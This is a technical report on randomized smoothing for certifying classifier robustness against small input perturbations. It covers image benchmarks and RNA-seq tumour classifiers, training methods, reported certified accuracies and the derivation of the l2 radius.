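# Randomized smoothing for certifying high-dimensional classifiers, including classifiers of RNA-seq data

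## Robustness certificates and RNA-seq inputs: the background

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier's answers provably stable. It runs an existing classifier on many copies of an input, with random noise added to each copy, and returns the most common answer. The share of copies that give this answer determines a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the result. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, which can be a neural network of any size. Because the share is estimated from a finite number of copies, the guarantee has a small probability of error, which the user sets in advance.

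Researchers developed randomized smoothing for images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest guarantee that can be derived from a classifier's vote shares alone. Their proof doesn't rely on the input being an image, so the guarantee holds for any input that is a list of numbers. RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) measures how active each gene in a tissue sample is, which produces a very long list of numbers.

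### Classifiers and the changes that fool them

A classifier is a function. Its input is a vector, meaning an ordered list of d numbers, and its output is one of k classes:

h : ℝᵈ → {1, …, k}

The dimension d is the number of pixels in a grey-scale image, or the number of genes in a tumour sample. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions and assigns one class to each. The decision boundary is where regions with different classes meet.

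An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ chosen to move an input x across the boundary, so that h(x + δ) ≠ h(x). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". To find one, they chose a wrong class and searched for the shortest δ that produced it while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this optimization problem exactly is hard, so they used an approximate solver. For every sample they tried, in every network they studied, it still found a visually near-identical image that the network misclassified.

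They also compared changes chosen to cause errors with random ones. One small network for reading handwritten digits got every training image wrong after chosen changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail completely on much smaller chosen changes. Randomized smoothing uses this tolerance of random noise to protect against chosen changes.

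Researchers call the search for such changes an "attack". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, keep the word for brevity but point out that their mathematics does not assume that anyone intends harm. An adversarial perturbation is the worst case among all small changes, whatever its cause.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a measure, and the usual choice is a norm, a function that assigns a length to a vector. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three that are in wide use. For the three-coordinate change δ = (3, 0, −4) they come out as follows:

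| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of coordinates that change | 2 |
| l2 | Euclidean length, √(3² + 0² + 4²) | 5 |
| l∞ | largest change to any one coordinate | 4 |

(Strictly, l0 is a count and lacks one of the properties of a norm, but it is usually called one.) Which of two changes is larger can depend on which of the three norms is used. The change (3, 3, 3) has an l0 norm of 3 and an l2 norm of about 5.2, so it is larger than (3, 0, −4) by both measures. Its l∞ norm is 3, so it is smaller by that measure.

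Gaussian smoothing gives a certificate that covers an l2 ball around an input x, which is the set of all points within l2 distance r of x. The same l2 length can come from one large change or many small ones, since changing m coordinates by an amount a each gives a length of a√m. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this for colour photographs, whose pixel values they rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. On the rescaled values, an l2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 original units, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each. The digit images above have 784 pixels, so an average change of 0.065 per pixel corresponds to an l2 length of 0.065 × √784, or about 1.8.

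Choosing a norm means assuming which changes count as small. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgement of visual similarity, and they use these three norms mostly because earlier work did. People can't judge the similarity of gene measurements by eye, so using the l2 norm for them needs a separate argument.

### Tested robustness and proved robustness

One way to assess a classifier's robustness is to attack it. A classifier is empirically robust if every known attack fails, but as Cohen and colleagues note, a failed attack shows only that this specific attack found no adversarial example.

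Defensive distillation shows how this goes wrong. It trains one network normally, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's class probabilities. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, one for each norm above, that succeeded on the distilled networks 100% of the time, so distillation had left the networks just as vulnerable as before. A decade later, Brau and colleagues described the same pattern for input filters, denoising steps and detectors of unusual inputs. Someone proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

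Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation inside a stated ball changes the classifier's prediction. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the proof applies to every point in the ball, regardless of how an attacker finds it.

Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network trained on heavily altered data, which may be hard to fool yet offer no way to prove it. Their other example is a linear classifier, which is easy to certify, though the certificate may cover only a tiny ball around the input.

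How large could the ball be? The exact robust radius of an input is the radius of the largest l2 ball around it in which the classifier keeps its answer, which is the same as the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign, the exact radius has a formula:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

With w = (1, 2, 2), b = −3 and x = (4, 1, 0), the score w·x + b is 3 and the l2 length of w is 3, so the exact robust radius is 3/3 = 1. The smallest change to x that reaches the boundary is (−1/3, −2/3, −2/3), which points opposite to w and has l2 length 1.

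Neural networks have no such formula. For standard networks built from ReLU units (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), deciding whether the prediction stays the same throughout a given ball around an input is NP-complete, so the computation needed for an exact answer can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Certification methods therefore compute a certified radius R, which is a provable lower bound on the exact robust radius. The prediction cannot change within R of the input, but it may or may not change farther away.

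A successful attack gives an upper bound on the exact radius. If a certificate gives 0.8 for some input and an attack has flipped the answer with a change of length 2.0, the exact radius lies between 0.8 and 2.0. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports that true robustness in classification often exceeds the certified bound by a factor of two or more. That factor comes from comparing certificates with attacks, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Some of the gap may be due to a loose certificate, and some may be due to attacks that failed to find a smaller change that flips the answer.

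The proofs use real numbers, but computers round, so the radius that a program computes can be slightly larger than the true one. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) therefore distinguishes the computed radius from the idealized radius of the theorem.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate establishes only that a classifier's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Some definitions take correctness into account. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) measures the radius against the true class, which makes it zero for every mistake. This report measures the radius against the classifier's own answer and considers correctness only when scoring a whole test set.

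A classifier's score is its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r.

| Sample | True cancer type | Classifier's answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breast | breast | 1.4 |
| 2 | lung | lung | 0.6 |
| 3 | kidney | kidney | 0.3 |
| 4 | lung | breast | 1.1 |
| 5 | colon | colon | 0.9 |

At r = 0 the certified accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy, 4 out of 5 or 80%. At r = 0.5 sample 3 drops out and the certified accuracy falls to 60%. At r = 1.0 only sample 1 is left, which gives 20%, and at r = 1.5 the certified accuracy is zero. Sample 4 has the second-largest radius in the table, 1.1, but never counts because the classifier is wrong about it and stays wrong everywhere within that radius.

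Certified accuracy never rises as r grows, so a figure is hard to interpret without its radius. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise level for each radius. These figures are lower bounds on how often the classifier is both right and robust, since an input whose exact radius is 2.5 but whose certified radius is only 1.9 counts as a failure at r = 2.0.

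### The normal distribution function and its inverse

Randomized smoothing converts a vote share (a probability) into a certified radius (a distance) using the normal distribution, the bell curve that Gaussian noise follows.

Let Z be a standard normal variable, a random number from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution function Φ(z) is the probability that Z is at most z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the value of z for which that probability is p.

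| p | Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 |

Half of all draws fall below 0, nine in ten fall below 1.28, and so on. The curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. (Anyone checking these values against NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* should add 0.5 to the entries, because that table gives the area between 0 and z.)

Φ⁻¹ is steep near 0 and 1. It rises by 1.28 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, by another 1.04 as p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and without limit as p approaches 1. Because the certified radius depends on the vote share through Φ⁻¹, the last few percent of the votes add a lot to the radius.

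### From a tumour to a vector

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and many genes carry instructions for making a protein. When a cell uses a gene, it copies that DNA into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene indicates how active the gene is. To measure these amounts, a laboratory extracts RNA from tissue, and a sequencing machine reads millions of short fragments, called reads. Software then matches the reads to places in the human genome and counts how many fall on each gene.

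Nobody can compare these raw counts directly. A long gene collects more reads than a short one that is equally active, and a sample that the machine reads more deeply has higher counts everywhere. A common correction is TPM, transcripts per million. It divides each gene's read count q by the gene's length L, then scales the results so that they add up to one million in every sample:

TPMᵢ = 10⁶ × (qᵢ / Lᵢ) / Σⱼ (qⱼ / Lⱼ)

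The GDC, a large US repository of cancer data, gives an example TPM calculation in its *mRNA Analysis Pipeline* documentation. A gene 3,000 bases long has 1,000 reads, or 333.3 reads per thousand bases. If reads per thousand bases sum to 9,000,000 over all genes, the gene's TPM is 333.3 × 1,000,000 / 9,000,000 = 37.04.

TPM values range from zero to many thousands, so analysts usually take logarithms. *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026) uses log2(TPM+1) as a gene's log-expression. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined for a gene with no reads, whose log-expression is 0. The gene in the example has a log-expression of log2(38.04), or 5.25. An increase of 1 on this scale means that TPM+1 has doubled, whatever the gene's initial expression level.

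The choice of normalization affects distances between samples. Since the TPM values in a sample always add up to a million, one very active gene pushes down the values of all the others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TPM, FPKM, or Normalized Counts?*, tested this effect on 20 human tumours, each grafted into three or four mice. When they grouped the samples by Euclidean distance between TPM values, grafts of the same tumour did not end up together for 4 of the 20 tumours. They did for all 20 when the team used counts normalized by DESeq2, which scales every sample to a common reference. The study is small, at 61 samples, but the finding bears on any l2 certificate for expression data because Euclidean distance is the l2 norm of the difference between two samples.

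The length of the vector depends on which genes one keeps. Release 50 of GENCODE, the reference catalogue of human genes, lists 78,733 genes, of which 19,442 code for proteins. The files Chowdhury and Kamal downloaded follow an older release and hold 60,660 genes each, 19,962 of them protein-coding. If one keeps only the protein-coding genes, each tumour becomes a vector of roughly 20,000 numbers.

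A classifier takes that vector and predicts, for example, the type of cancer. On 10,469 tumours of 33 types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, Chowdhury and Kamal reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.94 with 1,000 selected genes. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes, so rare cancers count as much as common ones. Most cohorts have only hundreds to a few thousand samples. Pudova, Pavlov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Machine Learning Models for Cancer Research* that having many more measurements than samples makes it easy for a model to fit quirks of its training data. High accuracy on unaltered test samples does not show how far each sample lies from the decision boundary.

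All of this describes bulk RNA-seq, which measures a piece of tissue as a whole; single-cell RNA-seq gives one such vector per cell.

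## The smoothed classifier: noise, voting and training for noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a second classifier g, the smoothed classifier, by the rule

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

In words, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x. N(0, σ²I) means that the noise ε consists of d independent random numbers, one for each coordinate of x, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the standard method, the user picks one noise level σ for all inputs.

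Suppose f returns "lung" on 80% of the noisy copies of a tumour's expression vector, "breast" on 15% and "kidney" on 5%. Then g returns "lung", with vote shares pA = 0.80 for the winner and pB = 0.15 for the runner-up. It returns "lung" even if f returns "breast" on the unaltered vector.

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, although its definition contains probabilities. Once f and σ are fixed, each vote share at x is a fixed number, and these shares determine g(x). Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies of x, and only these estimates are random.

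### An unstable classifier with a stable vote

The guarantee applies to g but not to f. Suppose f is right everywhere near x except in a flat slab 0.02 thick, whose near face is 0.1 from x. A change of length just over 0.1 can move x into the slab, so f has an adversarial example at that distance.

Now smooth f with σ = 0.5. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the slab matters, and that part is a normal variable with standard deviation 0.5. A noisy copy lands in the slab when this part is between 0.10 and 0.12, which is between 0.20 and 0.24 standard deviations. The probability is

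Φ(0.24) − Φ(0.20) = 0.59483 − 0.57926 = 0.01557

About 1.6% of the copies therefore fall in the slab, and the correct class has a vote share of about 0.984. For that share, the formula in the next section gives a certified radius of 1.08, more than ten times the distance at which f fails. Even if x moves to the middle of the slab, where f is wrong, only 1.6% of the copies fall in the slab and g is still right.

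The result depends on the slab being thin. If it were 1.0 thick, it would contain 41% of the copies, and the certified radius would drop to 0.12. Voting removes errors in small regions, but it can't remove a large region where f is wrong. Voting also leaves f itself as vulnerable as before, so deploying f without the vote gives no protection.

### Votes, averaged scores and test-time augmentation

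Most neural networks compute a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and f returns the class with the highest score. Averaging these scores over the noisy copies can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose a class in a two-class problem has scores of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 on three copies. It wins the vote by two to one, but its average score is 0.37, so the other class wins if scores are averaged.

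Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) use both rules in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They train with averaged scores, which change gradually with the input and so provide gradients that the training algorithm can follow. They then certify the classifier that counts votes.

Smoothing also resembles test-time augmentation, the common practice of classifying a few cropped or flipped versions of an image and averaging the results. This often improves accuracy, but it gives no guarantee. Five crops of x and five crops of x + δ can be ten different images, so the votes on the first five don't limit the votes on the other five. With Gaussian noise, the distribution of noisy copies around x overlaps the distribution around x + δ. The overlap depends only on the length of δ relative to σ, so the vote share at x limits how far the share can fall at x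 + δ. Voting on noisy copies also began partly as a heuristic. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier defences that did something similar without any proofs about it.

### Why the base classifier has to handle noise

The guarantee holds for any f, but it is of little use if f misclassifies noisy inputs. In high dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies of x lie close to x. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderate σ, noisy images have practically no overlap with natural ones. Training only on clean images therefore doesn't prepare a network for the noisy copies it must classify.

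Smoothing a network that has not been prepared for noise can severely reduce its accuracy. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this to an ordinary ImageNet network. The smoothed network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%, and it classified only 12% of unperturbed images correctly. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy for each class of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Before smoothing, an ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 78% on its worst class to 96% on its best. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, its accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one, which suggests that g was giving nearly every image the same label.

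If f returns "ship" on 99.9% of the noisy copies of every image, the high vote share gives a large certified radius, but most of the certified answers are wrong. Researchers therefore need an f whose answers under noise are both consistent and correct, and they have found several ways to get one.

### Training on noisy and adversarial inputs

The simplest way to train a classifier for noise is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each example during training and keeps the example's true label. The noise normally has the same σ as the noise used in the vote. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers this way.

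Jensen's inequality gives a reason to expect training on noisy copies to work. Training usually minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the score for the true class. The inequality implies that the average loss over noisy copies is never smaller than the loss of their average score. For example, if the scores on two noisy copies are 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the average score (0.5) is 0.69. Reducing the average loss on noisy copies therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss of the averaged scores.

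Salman and colleagues went further in 2019 and trained against attacks on the smoothed model. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a few noise vectors (between one and eight) and add them to the training example.
2. Average the network's scores over these copies, and work out which small change to the example would most reduce the average score of the true class.
3. Make that change, keep the example within a set l2 distance of the original, and repeat several times with the same noise vectors.
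4. Train f to give the true label on noisy copies of the resulting example.

The attack has to target the average score. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximizing the average loss instead, and found that such attacks didn't work well. Such attacks look for an adversarial example of the base network f that remains adversarial under noise, rather than an input where the smoothed model fails. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks f alone, also gave noticeably lower certified accuracies. All of this training only improves f, and the certificate still comes from the votes.

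On ImageNet at radius 0.5 the method raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% with the same network design.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Both methods require retraining the classifier. Salman and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by placing a denoiser D, a network that removes noise from images, in front of a fixed classifier f. Together they form a new base classifier, which outputs f(D(x + ε)) for the noisy input x + ε, and the guarantee applies to its smoothed version.

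The denoiser here only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, whereas the input filters that attackers defeated in the past tried to remove the adversarial perturbation, whose form the attacker chooses. If the denoiser removes the noise badly, the vote share falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

They found that a denoiser works better if it is trained to preserve the classifier's answer as well as restore the pixels. When they couldn't access the classifier, they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers and used it to protect commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 4% to 33% with access to the classifier and to 31% without it. A network trained with Gaussian augmentation reached 52% in the same comparison, so avoiding retraining still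 meant considerably lower certified accuracy.

Better denoisers removed most of that cost. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise, which makes it a ready-made denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. The only adjustment concerns scale. At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √αₜ plus noise of variance 1 − αₜ. Multiplying x + ε by √αₜ gives the right mixture when

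σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, αₜ is 0.8. One diffusion model therefore works for every noise level, whereas Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each.

Diffusion models normally generate an image in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that estimating the clean image in a single step is faster and gives higher classification accuracy. They argue that all the available information about x is already present at the first step, and that each later step adds new noise, which can only destroy some of that information.

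Denoising in a single step leaves an error equal to σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. The classifier therefore receives slightly wrong images, and the error grows with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes the denoised image especially misleading and fine-tune the classifier on those cases.

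### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, with the best σ for each radius:

| Method | Source | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 19 | 12 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed model | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56 | 28 | 20 |
| Diffusion denoiser, no training | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71 | 30 | 13 |
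| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on misleading noise | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 40 | 29 |

At radius 1.0, Gaussian augmentation reached 37%, the untrained diffusion denoiser 54% and the 2025 method 64%.

Some of the progress comes from better components. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier with 305 million parameters and 88.6% ordinary accuracy, far stronger than the 2019 networks. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the same untrained recipe with a smaller classifier, it reached 62% at radius 0.5 instead of 71%. Their own figures come from only 100 test images, so the standard error is more than four percentage points. The difference between 74% and 71% could therefore be sampling error, but the difference between 29% and 13% at radius 3.0 is too large to explain that way.

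CIFAR-10 has a longer record at small radii:

| Method | Source | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed model | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| Trained denoiser, fixed classifier | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79 | 66 | 49 | 36 |
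| Diffusion model as the classifier | *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) | 82 | 71 | 55 | 38 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on misleading noise | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 70 | 63 | 55 | 47 |

The 2024 method uses no separate classifier. For each class, it measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct the noisy image if the image is assumed to belong to that class, then picks the class with the best reconstruction. The 2024 method leads at the two smallest radii, the 2025 method leads at 1.0, and the two tie at 0.75. The tests for these two rows used about 500 images each.

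Large diffusion models are slow, and each of the thousands of noisy copies has to pass through one. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. On ImageNet it beat the 2022 diffusion approach by 5.3% on average across radii and cut the computation per prediction about 85-fold.

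*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still lists the dependence on noise training as one of the two main practical problems with smoothing. Its method avoids this dependence by replacing the network near x with a linear approximation and drawing votes from a distribution calculated from it. The reported accuracies are higher than those of standard smoothing, but the two sets of accuracies don't belong in the same ranking because the new method's votes come from the approximation and not from f.

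### The trade-off in the noise level

The tables above pick the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Cohen and colleagues listed the choice of σ and its cost on ImageNet:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy with no perturbation | Certified accuracy at the radii where this σ does best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
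| 1.0 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Certifying a large radius requires a large σ, because the certified radius is proportional to σ for a given vote share and a finite number of votes can never show that the share is exactly 1. With 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, even if all the votes agree. For σ = 0.25 that limit is 0.95, so a radius of 1.0 cannot be certified however good f is.

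More noise also hides the features that distinguish the classes. The classifier that certifies 12% of images at radius 3.0 classifies only 44% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 67% for the one with σ = 0.25. Someone who expects only small perturbations would lose accuracy by choosing the larger σ, in exchange for protection they don't need.

### Classes that lose ground

Noise lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. Suppose f returns class A inside a band that extends 1.5 on either side of x, and class B everywhere else. The table shows what happens to the band as σ grows, with exact vote shares.

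| σ | Vote share of A at the centre | Certified radius at the centre | Distance from the centre to the edge of g's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.866 | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.547 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 3.0 | 0.383 | none, since g returns B | no band left |

At σ = 2.0 the smoothed classifier assigns more than a third of the band to class B. Above σ = 2.22 it never predicts class A, although f hasn't changed. A class that occupies a narrow region surrounded by other classes is at risk of disappearing this way, because most noisy copies of its members fall outside the region.

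Mohapatra and colleagues proved that bounded decision regions shrink in this way when σ is large enough, and found a matching pattern in real classifiers. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ as the vote. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.12 correctly classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles, while one with σ = 1.0 correctly classified 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

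These networks were trained on noise, so noise training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The paper gives a two-class example. Most of the second class sits in a cluster next to the first class, and a small part lies far away on the other side. With enough noise the clusters blur together, and even the best possible classifier for the noisy data assigns nearly all of the second class to the first, which makes it useless for the second class.

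An average over the test set can hide this. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, the mean certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.0, even though accuracy on the worst class was only about 1% at σ = 3.0. Many papers report the average certified radius, which is somewhat stricter because it counts each wrong answer as a radius of zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using this metric.

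Their simplest argument compares two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always returns the first class, so it is right on half the inputs, with a vote share of 1. The other is right on every input, with a vote share of 0.9.

| Noisy copies per input | Average certified radius, constant classifier | Average certified radius, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
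| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. Its average radius can be made arbitrarily large with enough copies, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising another input's share from zero to 0.76.

Sun and colleagues also showed that this has affected research. The leading training methods on CIFAR-10 produced more vote shares near 1 for the correct class than plain Gaussian augmentation did, but also more near 0. Their higher average radius came from easy images, while they did worse on hard ones. To confirm this, the team changed Gaussian training to discard hard images and concentrate on easy ones, and got the highest average certified radius yet on CIFAR-10. They recommend publishing the full distribution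 of vote shares for the correct class.

Certified accuracy at a stated radius suffers less from this fault, because each input counts once however large its radius is. A single figure for all classes can still hide a class on which the classifier fails. For a tumour classifier that has to recognize rare cancers, the certified accuracy for each class matters more than the average.

### A different noise level for each input

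A single σ can be too large for some inputs and too small for others, so *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts σ for each input to make the certified radius as large as possible. Inputs far from the decision boundary get more noise than those close to it. Without retraining, this raised the best baseline's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

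Naively choosing σ separately for each input breaks the guarantee. Suppose the procedure picks σ = 0.25 for x and certifies a radius of 0.6. The certificate guarantees that the classifier with σ = 0.25 gives the same answer at every point within 0.6 of x. But the procedure may pick a different noise level, such as σ = 1.0, for a neighbour x′ at distance 0.3, and the classifier with σ = 1.0 may answer differently there. An attacker who moves x to x′ then changes the noise level along with the input, so the certificate for σ = 0.25 no longer applies.

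Alfarra and colleagues recognized this and added a memory that stores every classified input with its answer and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball but gets a different answer, the system returns the stored answer instead. It also trims any new ball that overlaps a stored ball with a different label. No such conflict arose in their experiments. The repair is sound, but it makes an answer depend on earlier inputs and prevents the system from processing inputs in parallel.

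Sun, Mao and Vechev published a fix that needs no memory in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025). They proved that σ only has to be constant within the ball being certified. If every point within distance Rσ of x gets the same noise level, and the ordinary certificate at that level has radius Rc, then the classifier's answer is constant within the smaller of Rσ and Rc.

To show that σ is locally constant, they use smoothing a second time. One classifier, smoothed with a fixed noise level, picks σ for each input from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its choice has a certified radius Rσ. A second smoothed classifier then labels the input using the chosen σ, with certified radius Rc. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if Rσ is 0.9 and Rc is 0.7, it is 0.7. Either certificate can fail, so each is allowed a failure probability of α/2, which keeps the total at or below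 α.

Their CIFAR-10 results, as certified accuracy in percent, show what the flexibility buys:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for all inputs | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 for all inputs | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 for all inputs | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| σ chosen per input | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

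The dual method beats σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table. It falls two to four points short of σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.25, but still certifies some inputs at 1.75 and 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. The comparison slightly favours the dual method because only its classifier had extra fine-tuning. The method also takes about 60% more computing time than standard smoothing.

On ImageNet, the dual method improved on the previous best per-input method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, reaching 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better at all three radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. At radius 2.0, a fixed σ of 1.0 reached 24.0%, compared with 17.0% for the dual method. A single well-chosen σ is therefore still the better choice on ImageNet when the relevant radius is known in advance.

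## The l2 radius and why it holds

The certified radii of standard smoothing all come from one formula. Suppose f returns class A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and no other class gets a share above pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A at every point x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The theorem has these conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent in each coordinate, with the same σ at x and at x + δ.
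- pA is at least as large as pB.
- The inequality ‖δ‖₂ < R is strict. At a distance of exactly R the two classes could tie, and g has no defined answer for a tie.

The theorem holds for any f, including one that is discontinuous or gives random answers. The formula contains neither the number of classes nor the dimension d. The theorem also holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB, which matters because a program can only estimate the shares.

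All the other classes together get a share of 1 − pA, so the runner-up can't have more than that. Setting pB = 1 − pA gives a simpler formula, which needs only one vote share and requires it to be above one half:

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.5 the two formulas give these radii:

| pA | pB | Radius, full formula | Radius, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
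| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.18 | none |

The formulas give the same radius in the first row because the runner-up has all the remaining votes. In the second row, the full formula multiplies the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.3) = −0.524, which is 0.777, by 0.25. The simple formula multiplies 0.253 by 0.5. Its radius is about a third smaller because it treats the remaining 40% of the votes as if they all went to one class. Cohen and colleagues use the simple formula because they found that most of the votes the winner doesn't get usually do go to a single class.

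In the slab example from the previous section, the correct class had a share of 1 − 0.01557 = 0.98443. Φ⁻¹(0.98443) is 2.155, and half of that is the radius of 1.08 given there.

### Two overlapping clouds of noise

The certificate has to cover every point x + δ in the ball, although the program queries f only on noisy copies of x. The proof works because the distributions of noisy copies of x and of x + δ overlap. Any point z could be drawn from either distribution, and f gives the same answer at z in both cases, so the only difference is the probability of drawing z.

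Call a noisy copy of x X, and a noisy copy of x + δ Y. The ratio of their densities at a point z is

density of Y / density of X = exp( (‖δ‖s − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² )

Here s = δ·(z − x)/‖δ‖ is how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. All the other coordinates cancel because the two clouds have the same shape and differ only by a shift along δ, so the dimension does not appear in the theorem. σ must be the same at both points because the other coordinates would not cancel if the clouds had different widths.

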